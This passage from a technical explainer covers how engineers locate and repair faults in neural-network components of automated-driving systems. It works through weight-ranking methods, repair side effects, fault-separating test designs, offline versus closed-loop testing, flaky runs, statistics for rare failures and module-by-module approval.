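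The requirement can be at fault even if the detector meets it. To check this, engineers can use a simulator to produce object lists with as many errors as the requirement permits, and pass them to the rest of the chain. For example, the lists might omit a pedestrian in 1% of images, with the omissions occurring in runs of ten images. If the car then hits pedestrians too often, the requirement is too weak, and a better training set would not correct it.

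### How a weight becomes suspicious

Some methods search the trained network itself for the weights or neurons behind a wrong output. They need a measure of how much each weight contributed. One such measure is the forward impact, which the repair tool *Arachne* (2019) combines with a measure of how strongly the error depends on the weight. For a weight *w*, it is

*I*(*w*) = | (*w* · *o* / Σₘ |*w*ₘ · *o*ₘ|) · ∂*y*/∂*n* |

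Here *o* is the value that the weight multiplies, and the sum covers all the inputs of the same neuron. The last factor is how much the network's output *y* changes for a small change in the neuron's output *n*.

Suppose a neuron receives the values 2 and 1 through weights of 0.3 and −0.4. The products are 0.6 and −0.4, and their absolute values add up to 1. If the network's output changes by 0.5 for each unit of the neuron's output, the forward impacts are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

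Some weights matter for every image, so a large impact alone does not make a weight suspect. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto et al., 2025) describes a tool used at Fujitsu that selects weights with a large impact on the images the model got wrong, but excludes those with an equally large impact on the images it got right. Neuron-level methods make the same comparison using how often each neuron is active in failed and successful cases. This gives a shorter list to examine, but each neuron on it may have hundreds of weights.

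### Whether weights can be the fault

If radiation has flipped a bit in a weight, that weight can reasonably be called the fault, because restoring its old value removes the error. But a network that misses people in dark coats has no earlier, correct values to restore.

The argument for still looking for faulty weights is that the choice of weights affects whether a repair succeeds. *Arachne*, which searches for better values for selected weights, repaired models most often when it selected the weights by both measures, and repaired none when it selected them at random. *Arachne* concludes that localisation is necessary.

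However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that a method for locating the layers in which a language model stores a fact did not help identify the best layer to edit. Researchers could change the fact by editing weights in other layers. In one variant of the task, the localisation results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

Finding the right location may also not be enough to repair a fault. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) had a language model repair small networks by editing their weights. In the pilot, ordinary training restricted to the units that the language model had edited did not repair the networks.

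These findings are compatible. Some weights influence a wrong answer much more than others, so changing them is a good way to correct it, but that does not make them the reason for the error. Stronger brakes might also have prevented the collision, even if the old brakes were not at fault. For the missed pedestrian, it is more useful to call the gap in the training data the fault and the weights a possible place for the repair, because a developer who knows only the weights can't tell which other pedestrians the detector will miss.

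### Ranking weights from whole runs

Most of these methods need to know whether each single output was correct. For a network that controls a physical system, this is often impossible. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation*, name three obstacles:

- **Non-modularity.** Engineers can observe the controller properly only while it operates within the whole system.
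- **Temporal decision logic.** A failure usually results from a sequence of decisions and not from a single one.
- **Lack of ground truth.** Nobody can say whether a certain acceleration was right at a certain moment, only whether the car later came too close to the one ahead.

These methods are limited to networks that make control decisions, since engineers can test perception networks in isolation. They would therefore suit a learned speed controller better than the detector in the braking chain.

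The method in Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SpectAcle*, ranks weights by using the verdict on the whole run:

1. It runs a set of tests and finds the moment at which each failed run first breaks the requirement.
2. At every time step up to that moment, or to the end of a successful run, it ranks the weights in each layer by forward impact. It counts the highest-ranked ones as involved.
3. It adds up each weight's involvement in failed and successful runs. Failed runs are shorter, so it scales their counts up to give every run equal influence.
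4. It calculates a score for each weight with a formula from spectrum-based localisation.

One of the formulas is

score = *e*_f / (*e*_f + *n*_f + *e*_p)

where *e*_f and *n*_f count the steps in failed runs in which the weight was involved or not involved, and *e*_p counts its involvement in successful runs. Lyu and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has two weights, of which only the one with the larger impact counts as involved. In a successful run of four steps, this is weight A three times and weight B once. A second run fails at its third step, and weight B has the larger impact throughout. Scaling turns these three steps into four. Weight B scores 4 / (4 + 0 + 1) = 0.8, and weight A scores 0 / (0 + 4 + 3) = 0.

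A variant gives more influence to the steps just before the violation. It did better in 63% of comparisons and worse in 32%.

#### Results against the baselines

The researchers tested the method on simulations of a cruise control, an engine's fuel supply, a steam condenser and a water tank. The networks had between 18 and 675 weights. The researchers created faulty versions of each network by changing one to five weights, and kept the 6,067 versions that passed between 10% and 90% of 100 tests. They compared the method with random selection and with a simpler version that counts every weight with any forward impact as involved.

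The results fall into 13 groups, one for each combination of network and requirement. The figures below are averages over these groups and over lists of different lengths, up to 20% of all weights. The method and the simpler version both use the variant that emphasises late steps.

| Method | Share of the changed weights on the list |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 10% |
| Simpler version | 19% |
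| *SpectAcle*, with one of its best settings | 31% |

The simpler version did better in two of the 13 groups, both for the larger cruise-control network. The lists also contain many false alarms. For a network with 450 weights, a list of 20% has 90 entries, and at least 85 of them are weights that nobody changed.

The method for neurons, called Tactical, looks for patterns of activity over time. The most useful pattern was a rise in a neuron's output within a short interval. On 2,788 faulty versions, the same kind of average was 21% for this pattern and 10% for random selection, the only baseline. For one condenser network, the pattern was no better than random selection. Of the formulas tested, the Tarantula score was the best for neurons but the worst for weights.

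Lyu and colleagues also trained six controllers badly, so that the errors came from training rather than from weights changed by hand. This makes them better evidence than the artificial faults. The controllers passed 53% to 89% of their tests before the repair, and a search for better values for the weights of the suspicious neurons raised all six to 100%. But the search optimised the controllers for the same tests that measured its success, so the score does not show how they would perform on other tests. Neither study tried the same repair on randomly chosen weights, which would have shown whether the localisation was necessary. A driving network with millions of weights would also be a much harder case.

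### Errors inside an end-to-end network

In an end-to-end network, engineers have no object list to correct, so they have to look for signs of the pedestrian in the network's internal values. UniAD makes this easier because it can output objects and their predicted paths. If the pedestrian is missing from the objects, the error probably arose in tracking or earlier. If she is there but her predicted path is wrong, engineers should look at the later stages first.

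Developers can also add an auxiliary task, an extra output that they train together with the main one. For example, they might train a network that steers a car to also mark every pedestrian in the image. If the network already exists, engineers can leave it unchanged and train a probe, a small separate model that predicts something, such as the pedestrian's position, from the internal values of one layer. If a probe on layer 5 can locate the pedestrian and a probe on layer 20 cannot, the network may have lost the information between those layers, or it may have kept it in a form that the second probe cannot decode.

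A correct readable output doesn't prove that the network used the information when it planned the path. Suppose a layer contains a value *a*, which is 1 if a pedestrian is in the lane, and a value *b*, which is 1 if the brake lights of a car ahead are on. Both are otherwise 0. The following layers calculate the braking as 0 × *a* + 8 × *b*. A probe can read *a* perfectly, and an auxiliary output could display the pedestrian on a screen, but the car brakes only for brake lights. An engineer who trusted the display would wrongly conclude that the braking calculation had taken the pedestrian into account.

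To find out whether the network uses a value, engineers have to change it and observe the planned path. In this example, changing *a* from 0 to 1 does not affect the braking. In a real network, the information is usually spread over many values, and changing them by hand may produce a combination that never occurs in operation.

A safer source of values is a nearly identical scene in which the car braked, such as one with the same pedestrian in a light coat. Engineers can copy the internal values for the area around the pedestrian from that scene into the failed one, one layer at a time. If the network then plans to brake, the copied values contained a difference that affected braking. Copying an entire layer would prove little, because in a network that passes data only forwards, every later layer would repeat the calculation from the other scene.

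*Does Localization Inform Editing?* examined a technique of this kind. Its results suggest that even if engineers find where the network lost the information about the pedestrian, they may have to change a different part of the network.

### Repair and its side effects

Nakagawa and colleagues distinguish three types of repair: correcting the training program, retraining the network on additional or better-chosen data, and changing the weights directly. Fine-tuning is a shorter form of retraining that starts from the existing weights. According to *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026), retraining on additional data often takes a lot of computation and does not guarantee that a particular defect disappears. *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025) adds that fine-tuning relies on statistical correlations, so the correction may not carry over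 to new situations. For example, if all the new images of dark coats come from one street, the detector may improve only on that street.

A repair also has to leave correct answers intact. *RepTran* (2026) presents a repair method for transformers, a common type of network. It measures the repair rate, which is the share of targeted errors that a repair corrects, and the break rate, which is the share of previously correct answers that it makes wrong. The method had an average repair rate of 74.7% and a break rate of 1.5%, compared with 17.1% and 0.2% for *Arachne*.

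A small break rate can outweigh a large repair rate because a good network has far more correct answers than wrong ones. Suppose a detector is right on 9,900 of 10,000 images. With the average rates from *RepTran*, a repair aimed at the other 100 would correct about 75 and break about 149 of the 9,900. Developers might still accept the repair if the corrected images show pedestrians close to the car and the newly broken ones show distant parked cars.

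#### Repair without new errors

Nakagawa and colleagues tried to repair a network without introducing any new errors. The network sorts images of cars into seven classes, and they used 10,186 images collected by Fujitsu. Their tool changed selected weights and rewarded each classification that was corrected and each correct one that stayed correct. They ran each of 66 combinations of settings ten times.

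For partly hidden cars, repairs could avoid lowering overall accuracy, but some previously correct results became wrong. For confusions between front and rear views, some settings caused no new errors, although the gain in accuracy was small. Requiring no new errors on either the training or the test images left very few repairs, sometimes one and sometimes none. In some cases the tool left the weights almost unchanged.

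The tool also favoured easy repairs because it gave every corrected image the same credit. This would be a poor rule for the braking chain. People in dark coats are rare and hard to detect, so the tool would probably repair other errors first. Developers could give images of them more credit, but Nakagawa and colleagues leave such a method to future work.

Repair can work much better in small networks with well-defined tasks. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, the language model's edits removed all 16 flaws it had detected, and 14 of the edits broke no correct decisions in the first check. A further search through about 20 million requests per repair found no broken decisions for 12 of them. A scripted repair, which was given the broken rule, also corrected every network, but it broke correct decisions in 6 of 18 networks, in one case for 5,074 requests.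 Fine-tuning repaired all the networks within seconds. A pedestrian detector can't be checked this thoroughly, because no rule gives the right answer for 20 million new images.

#### Effects on the rest of the chain

D. Sculley and colleagues at Google summed up the wider problem in 2015 as "changing anything changes everything". They meant that a change to one of a learned model's inputs or settings can alter how the model uses all the others. Such a change can also affect components that depend on the model's output, such as the planner that engineers had tuned to a detector whose distance estimates were 20% too short.

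A change that looks minor in a test of the detector can have a large effect on the tracker's output. Suppose the old detector reported a false object in the car's path in 1% of images, independently in each image. The tracker needs three detections in a row, which would occur by chance with a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. At 36,000 images an hour, the car would brake needlessly about once in 28 hours. If developers then retrain the detector to find more people in dark coats and its rate of false objects rises to 3%, the probability of three in a row rises to 0.03³, which is 27 times as high, and the car would brake needlessly about once an hour.

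The trajectory predictor may need retraining as well. If it was trained on the old detector's object lists, it has had few examples of the faint, briefly visible pedestrians that the new detector adds, so the unchanged predictor may predict their paths poorly. Developers therefore have to repeat the tests of the whole chain after a repair, including tests unrelated to dark coats.

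## Designing tests that can locate a fault

When developers rerun the tests of the whole chain after a repair and one fails, they know only that a fault exists somewhere. *Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Ebert and Weyrich, 2019), an overview of test methods, lists difficult fault localisation as a weakness of integration tests, which run several components together. To find the fault, developers need a set of tests whose results differ depending on where it is.

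### Tests that separate faults

Suppose the simulated car has hit the pedestrian. An engineer repeats the scene with correct object lists in place of the output of perception (here the detector and tracker), and again with correct predicted paths in place of the predictor's. If planning includes the brake controller, the results should be:

| Faulty part | Full chain | Correct object lists | Correct predicted paths |
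|---|---|---|---|
| None | pass | pass | pass |
| Perception | fail | pass | pass |
| Prediction | fail | fail | pass |
| Planning | fail | fail | fail |
| Perception and prediction | fail | fail | pass |

The full-chain test fails for every fault, so its result alone cannot locate any of them. The three tests together identify any single fault, because faults in perception, prediction and planning each produce a different combination of results.

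The row for faults in both perception and prediction is the same as the row for a fault in prediction alone. If both are faulty, an engineer who repaired only the predictor would find that the car still hits the pedestrian. A separate perception test, which compares the object lists with the true positions, can distinguish the two cases because it fails if both parts are faulty and passes if only the predictor is.

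A planning fault can hide other faults in the same way. Three parts have eight possible combinations of faults, including no faults, but the three tests in the table can produce only four different sets of results. Adding the perception test raises this to six. To distinguish a planning fault from faults in both planning and prediction, the engineer also needs a separate test of the predictor. In general, *n* parts have 2ⁿ combinations, so telling them all apart takes at least *n* pass-or-fail tests.

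The table assumes that every test that includes a faulty part fails. This holds only if no other part masks the fault. If the planner slows down for any object within 15 metres, for example, the car may stop in time even though the predicted path is wrong. The scene must also contain the condition that triggers the fault. A detector that misses people in dark coats at dusk will pass every test with a light coat at midday.

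Results that are impossible under this assumption are still informative. For example, if the detector reports distances 20% too short and the planner's settings compensate for it, the full chain passes but the test with correct object lists fails. No row of the table has this combination, so it suggests two errors that cancel each other out.

### From one component to the closed loop

Engineers can arrange such tests in a sequence, so that each one adds something the previous one left out. For the predictor, the sequence might be:

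| Test | What runs | What it adds | Where to look if this is the first to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component alone | the predictor, with correct object lists | a verdict on each output | the predictor |
| Component with its real predecessor | the predictor, with recorded lists from the real detector and tracker | the errors that the predictor will really receive | the object lists, and how the predictor handles their errors |
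| Chain segment with ideal inputs | predictor, planner and brake controller, in a closed loop with correct object lists | the later components and the car's movement | the planner, the controller, or how the three work together |
| Full closed loop | the whole chain | the effect of the car's movement on the camera images | perception errors that the rest of the chain cannot tolerate |

The second test would probably have exposed the problem in the Tempe crash, which appeared only when the predictor received the real, changing labels. Developers could have fixed it either by stabilising the labels or by making the predictor keep the pedestrian's earlier positions. Which team had to act would have depended on the requirements for label changes, not on the test result.

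*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) divides the field into tests of single modules and tests of the whole system, with the system tests covering problems that arise when modules work together. The two middle tests in the sequence can reveal some of these problems while only a few components could be the cause.

### Recorded data or a closed loop

Tests on recorded data are fast and repeatable, and would save developers a great deal of time if they could replace closed-loop runs. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) examined whether they can for three public networks that steer a car from camera images. Collecting results for more than 700 scenarios took about 350 hours of simulation.

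In the recorded-data test, a network received a fixed series of images, and the researchers averaged the difference between its steering angles and the correct ones. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the simulated car, and the researchers measured how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane, counting 1.5 metres or more as a safety violation.

All the large errors on recorded data led to severe violations in the closed loop, but many violations also occurred in scenarios where the errors on recorded data had been small. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier version of the study with two of the three networks, reported the same result and attributed it to accumulating errors.

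Suppose a network leaves the car pointing 1 degree too far to the left. On recorded data the error remains 1 degree, because the next image comes from wherever the human driver was. In a closed loop at 50 km/h, the car drifts 0.24 metres to the left every second and is 1.5 metres off centre after about six seconds, unless the network corrects it. Correcting it means steering from a position that human drivers rarely get into, so examples may be rare in the training data.

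Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as certain roads or weather, under which the two tests agree and engineers could therefore skip the simulation. They found none that predicted agreement with a probability above 71%.

Simulated images can introduce errors of their own. The researchers compared 92 simulated image series with similar stretches of a real recording. For two of the three networks, the average error on simulated and real images differed by at most 2.5 degrees in about 96% of pairs. The third network met this limit in only 66% of pairs. In the rest, it did worse on the simulated images, possibly because it had adapted too closely to the texture of real ones. The limit was generous, since the networks' average errors on the whole real recording were only 0.9 to 1.4 degrees. An engineer who sees a network fail in simulation should therefore consider the simulator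 as a possible cause.

#### Newer comparisons

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published scores of whole driving networks. The traditional score on recorded data is the average distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. For seven networks, this distance hardly predicted the score in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would be a perfect prediction, but the values in its table give only about −0.14. UniAD had the smallest distance of the seven and the second-lowest closed-loop score.

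A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, also uses recordings, but it checks a planned four-second path for collisions, leaving the road and progress along the route, among other things. Across eight networks, its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score. The collision check alone had a correlation of only 0.45, probably because all eight networks scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it.

The rankings did not fully agree, as a network called SafeDrive ranked third in NAVSIM but fifth in the closed loop. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to penalties for slow driving, but this is doubtful, because they also write that the scoring rules behind these figures treat slow driving separately from the driving score. The comparison also covered only eight networks, and a score that ranks networks well does not show why a particular car left the road.

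*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends at least one test of each kind. It also notes that closed-loop results depend on details of the controller and simulator that may not appear in recordings.

When recorded-data tests and simulation disagree, an engineer can use the difference to narrow the search for the fault. Suppose a steering network does well on recorded data but leaves the lane in simulation. The engineer saves the images from the failed run, calculates the correct steering angle for each and repeats the recorded-data test on them. If the errors are now large, the network steers poorly from off-centre positions, and its training data may need more images from such positions. If the errors are still small, the engineer should check for accumulated drift, delays and problems in the controller.

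### Searching for failures with one faulty module

In many of the collisions that existing testing tools find, several modules make errors. Wang and colleagues therefore built MoDitector to search for clearer cases, in which only one module, chosen by the developer, makes an error.

The tool needs an oracle for each module, and it takes them from the simulator and from the messages between modules:

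| Module | What the tool compares | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | detected and true outlines of objects | an error value above 0.5 |
| Prediction | the predicted path and the true later path, shifted by perception's position error | a deviation above 0.1 metres, with less weight for distant objects |
| Planning | the planned path and the predicted paths of detected objects | any contact between them |
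| Control | the planned and actual position and speed | a total deviation above 0.05 |

The shift in the second row is meant to separate primary from propagated errors. If the detector places a pedestrian half a metre too far to the left and the predictor's whole path is off by the same amount, the predictor has added no error. The shift corrects for a wrong position but not for a wrong speed. If the tracker's speed is out by 3 metres per second, the path is 1.5 metres out after half a second, and the tool attributes the error to the predictor.

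The error value for perception is

δ = 1 − (1/*N*) Σₙ ((*D* − *d*ₙ)/*D*) · *IoU*ₙ

where *N* is the number of detected objects within the range *D*, *d*ₙ is the distance to object *n*, and *IoU*ₙ is the overlap between its detected and true outlines, from 0 to 1. Taken literally, the formula has two weaknesses. A pedestrian whom the detector misses completely is not among the detected objects, so she does not enter the sum. And if the only object is at 60% of the range, even a perfect outline gives an error value of 0.6, which is above the limit.

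In practice, the tool also checks only for errors in the last half-second before the collision. At 50 km/h, the car travels 7 metres in that time but needs 15 metres to stop. Suppose the detector first finds the pedestrian at image 50 and the car hits her at image 60. The detector works correctly throughout the last half-second, but every path the planner can still choose leads to a collision, so the tool would identify the planner as the faulty component. In the scenarios Wang and colleagues tested, corrections that began within the last half-second prevented most collisions, so the error that mattered was usually recent. At higher speeds, engineers would need a longer window.

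#### The search and its results

MoDitector finds its scenarios by varying earlier ones:

1. It picks an earlier scenario, with a preference for high scores.
2. It changes the scenario. A high-scoring one gets small changes to the weather and to the speeds of other road users, while a low-scoring one usually gets new routes and conditions.
3. It runs the new scenario in the simulator and calculates its score.
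4. If there was no suitable collision but the score is higher than that of the earlier scenario, it keeps the new one for further changes.

The score is

φ = Σₜ (δ_chosen − δ_others) − *d*_min

where δ_chosen is the error of the chosen module, δ_others is the average error of the other modules, and *d*_min is the smallest distance between the car and anything else. The sum covers the last half-second. The score rises when the chosen module does badly, the others do well and the car comes close to a collision.

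Wang and colleagues tested the tool on Pylot in four situations, including joining a motorway and turning left at a junction. In three-hour runs, it found an average of 216.7 suitable collisions, of which 75.3 were due to prediction, 71.7 to planning, 55.3 to perception and 14.3 to control. The best existing tool found 79.0, hardly more than the roughly 70 found with random scenarios. When the researchers removed the module errors from the score, the number due to prediction fell from 75.3 to 33.

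These counts are mainly useful for repair. A developer of the predictor gets 75 collisions in which, by the tool's measures, everything else worked. The counts do not show how often each module causes collisions in traffic, because the tool deliberately searches for collisions.

#### How often a module error leads to a failure

Wang and colleagues also disturbed the output of one module at a time in 100 scenarios that had previously run without failure. They did this three times at each strength of disturbance. The share of runs that then failed varied as follows:

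| Disturbed output | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object outlines, by up to 10%, 20% or 50% | 1–7% | 1–9% | 9–29% |
| Predicted paths, by up to 0.1, 0.5 or 1 metre | 1–2% | 15–20% | 39–57% |
| Planned path, by up to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 metres | 3–4% | 11–19% | 28–34% |

Most weak or medium errors were therefore harmless, and an engineer who treated every one as a fault would waste a lot of time. But the disturbances were random, so the table may understate the danger of lasting errors.

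The same strong disturbance of the outlines caused 9 failures in one set of 100 runs and 29 in another. Sets of 100 independent runs would differ this much by chance only about once in 700 cases, so something else probably varied between the two sets.

### Verdicts when runs vary

A test is flaky if it can both pass and fail on the same software. The variation may come from the system or from its surroundings. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) studies one case of each: a lift system that uses random numbers to assign lifts, and a mobile robot whose runs vary because of the simulation and communication software.

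Estimates of how many driving tests are flaky vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure, and discarded them. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky. Someone looking for a fault should be slow to discard such tests, because a collision in one run out of 20 may come from the simulator or from a rare delay in the car's own software.

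#### Did the replacement help?

Suppose the car hits the pedestrian in 6 of 10 runs with the real detector and in 1 of 10 with correct object lists. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the replacement had no effect. With 7 collisions in 20 runs, there are 77,520 equally likely ways to choose the runs in which they happen. In 4,440 of these, the collisions split 6 to 1 or more unevenly, in either direction. The probability is therefore

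*p* = 4,440 / 77,520 ≈ 0.057

which is just above the customary limit of 0.05. With the same proportions in twice as many runs, 12 of 20 and 2 of 20, *p* falls to about 0.002.

Weaker effects take more runs to detect. If a replacement halves the collision rate from 60% to 30%, engineers need about 50 runs with it and 50 without it for an 80% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05.

They should also fix the number of runs in advance. If they keep adding runs until *p* drops below 0.05, they will too often find an effect that does not exist. The same problem arises when they try several replacements. If they try four that have no effect, the chance that at least one appears to help or harm can reach 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A simple correction is to divide the 0.05 limit by four, which gives 0.0125. The result from 20 runs each would still meet this stricter limit.

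Random variation also affects delta debugging, in which engineers remove parts of a failed scene until only those needed for the failure remain. Suppose the collision happens in 60% of runs. If an engineer removes a parked van and the next run ends without a collision, this is only weak evidence that the van was needed, because 40% of runs with the van also end that way. If removing the van made no difference, four runs in a row without a collision would happen only 2.6% of the time.

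#### Showing that a failure is rare

After a repair, engineers want to show that the failure has become rare. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they need enough runs that

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which requires 2,995 runs without a single failure. At just under three minutes a run, MoDitector's average, this takes about six days on one simulator. If one run fails, the total rises to about 4,700.

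All these calculations assume that the runs do not influence one another. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests checking this with the turning point test. The engineer lists one value from each run in order, such as the smallest distance to the pedestrian, and counts the values that are higher than both neighbours or lower than both. In *n* independent runs, the expected number is 2(*n* − 2)/3. For 20 runs that is 12, with a standard deviation of 1.8. If the engineer counts only 7, something is probably carrying over from run to run, such as data the simulator has not cleared from memory. *Assurances in Software Testing* recommends starting every run from the same state.

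### Choosing test data for an AI component

More runs of the same scene will not reveal a weakness that the scene does not trigger. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, propose a way to find missing test data. They borrow from defect-based testing, in which testers choose cases for their potential to reveal a particular kind of defect:

1. Choose a measure of the test data and identify the kind of defect it addresses. For example, the share of all pairs of conditions that occur in the data can reveal gaps in coverage.
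2. Apply the measure to the existing test data, and add images if the result is below the target.
3. Run the component on the new images. If it does worse than before, they have revealed a weakness.
4. Repeat the process with another measure if necessary.

Sahu and Carlan tested a network that marks railway tracks in images. The test images covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7%. But people had chosen the labels by hand, and none of the images showed fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog, the overlap between marked and true areas fell from 58% to 44%. In a second trial, a network that recognises stop signs missed 3.3% of them in the original images and 32.6% with artificial snow. Likewise, if clothing is not among the labels, a pedestrian data set could cover every pair of light and weather conditions and still contain no dark coats.

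A weakness of the third step is that any sufficiently bad image lowers performance. Random noise reduced the overlap for the railway network to about 5%, and one set of synthetic images made the other network miss 98% of stop signs. Such results matter for safety only if similar images can occur in operation. Sahu and Carlan say that the use of synthetic test data needs more research.

To find a triggering condition, engineers also need images that differ in only a few known ways. Suppose the detector has these miss rates:

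| | Light coat | Dark coat |
|---|---|---|
| Midday | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Dusk | 0.5% | 40% |

A tester who varied the coat only at midday, and the time of day only with light coats, would find nothing unusual. The weakness appears only when the test data include darker coats at other times of day.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of test conditions. To show with 95% confidence that a miss rate is below 1%, engineers need 299 independent images without a miss. Consecutive images of the same person aren't independent, so they don't count separately. Five conditions with four values each have 1,024 combinations, and testing every combination this way would take over 300,000 images. If engineers check only pairs of values from different conditions, there are 160 pairs, and each image covers ten of them. In the ideal case, 4,784 images would then be enough, but the engineers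 could overlook a weakness that appears only when three conditions coincide.

### Regression tests after retraining

Regression tests check whether a change has broken something that worked before. In ordinary software, engineers can often trace which functions depend on a changed line and repeat only the tests that involve those functions. No accepted method of this kind exists for machine learning, according to *Ansätze für eine modulare Absicherung hochautomatisierter Fahrzeuge* (Klamann, 2024), a German dissertation on approving automated vehicles module by module. Developers therefore have to repeat the tests after a change.

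Ebert and Weyrich propose a model of the dependencies between components, which a program would use to select the tests that a change affects. They report no measurements of how well this works. Selecting tests for a retrained network would be difficult because any of its outputs may have changed. The results of Ul Haq and colleagues also suggest that developers cannot safely skip closed-loop runs just because the new network does well on recorded data.

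Recorded data can still show developers where to look first if they compare the old and new networks image by image. Suppose the old detector missed a pedestrian in 100 of 10,000 images and the new one does so in 90. That net improvement of 10 could combine 60 pedestrians that only the new detector found with 50 that only the old one found. If 40 of those 50 are children, the developers have located a new weakness before running any simulations.

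The old detector is also a useful substitute in the closed loop because its object lists contain realistic errors, unlike correct object lists. Suppose a new software version contains a retrained detector and a changed planner, and the car fails a scenario that it used to pass. Engineers can test all four combinations of the old and new detectors and planners. If the car fails only with both new components, neither is solely responsible. For example, the new detector may report pedestrians earlier but with less certain positions, and the new planner may ignore objects whose positions are uncertain.

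Developers should add every scenario that has exposed a fault to the regression tests. If they also retrain the component on images from that scenario, they need new images of the same kind to test the repair.

### Approving vehicles module by module

All this repetition would be unnecessary if engineers could approve each module separately. They could then replace a detector and test only the detector, or use the same planner in several car models. Klamann investigates whether module tests can be thorough enough to make integration and system tests unnecessary while the vehicle still reaches the desired level of safety. He writes that the final safety argument is currently permissible only for the whole system.

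He breaks the hypothesis down into three claims that developers would have to support:

- They can specify a module as completely as a system, including everything it depends on.
- Their module tests are valid and complete enough to replace the system tests.
- They made no mistakes when they divided the system's requirements among the modules.

Klamann finds that the first two claims leave uncertainties, because information can get lost when engineers translate system requirements into module requirements. To reduce this loss, he developed a detailed interface description that records each signal's format and meaning, what influences it, and what it affects elsewhere. For an object list, the description might include how old the data may be and how the planner uses the positions.

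He demonstrated the description on the prototype vehicles of the German research project UNICARagil. For each fault or mistake that tests had revealed there, he identified at least one entry in the description that could have helped developers avoid it or detect it earlier. This evidence relies on hindsight, because it is easier to see which entry matters once the fault is known than to think of that entry when filling in the description beforehand.

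The main limit of modular approval is that a vehicle can fail although every module meets its requirement. Suppose the planner starts braking when the reported distance to the pedestrian is 17 metres, and the car normally needs 14.9 metres to stop. The requirements allow two deviations:

- The brakes may be 10% weaker than intended, which increases the stopping distance to 16.2 metres.
- The object list may arrive 0.1 seconds late, so that the pedestrian is really 15.6 metres away when braking starts.

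The car stops in time with either deviation alone. With both, it needs 16.2 metres to stop but has only 15.6, so it hits the pedestrian even though every module test passes.

Engineers can prevent this case by adding up the permitted deviations in advance and making the planner brake at 17.6 metres or more. They can't do the same for a detector whose only requirement is to find 99% of pedestrians, because this figure doesn't limit how many pedestrians it can miss in a row. A test of the full chain can reveal such a failure. If every module then passes its own tests, engineers should look for the fault in the requirements, or in conditions that the module tests left out.
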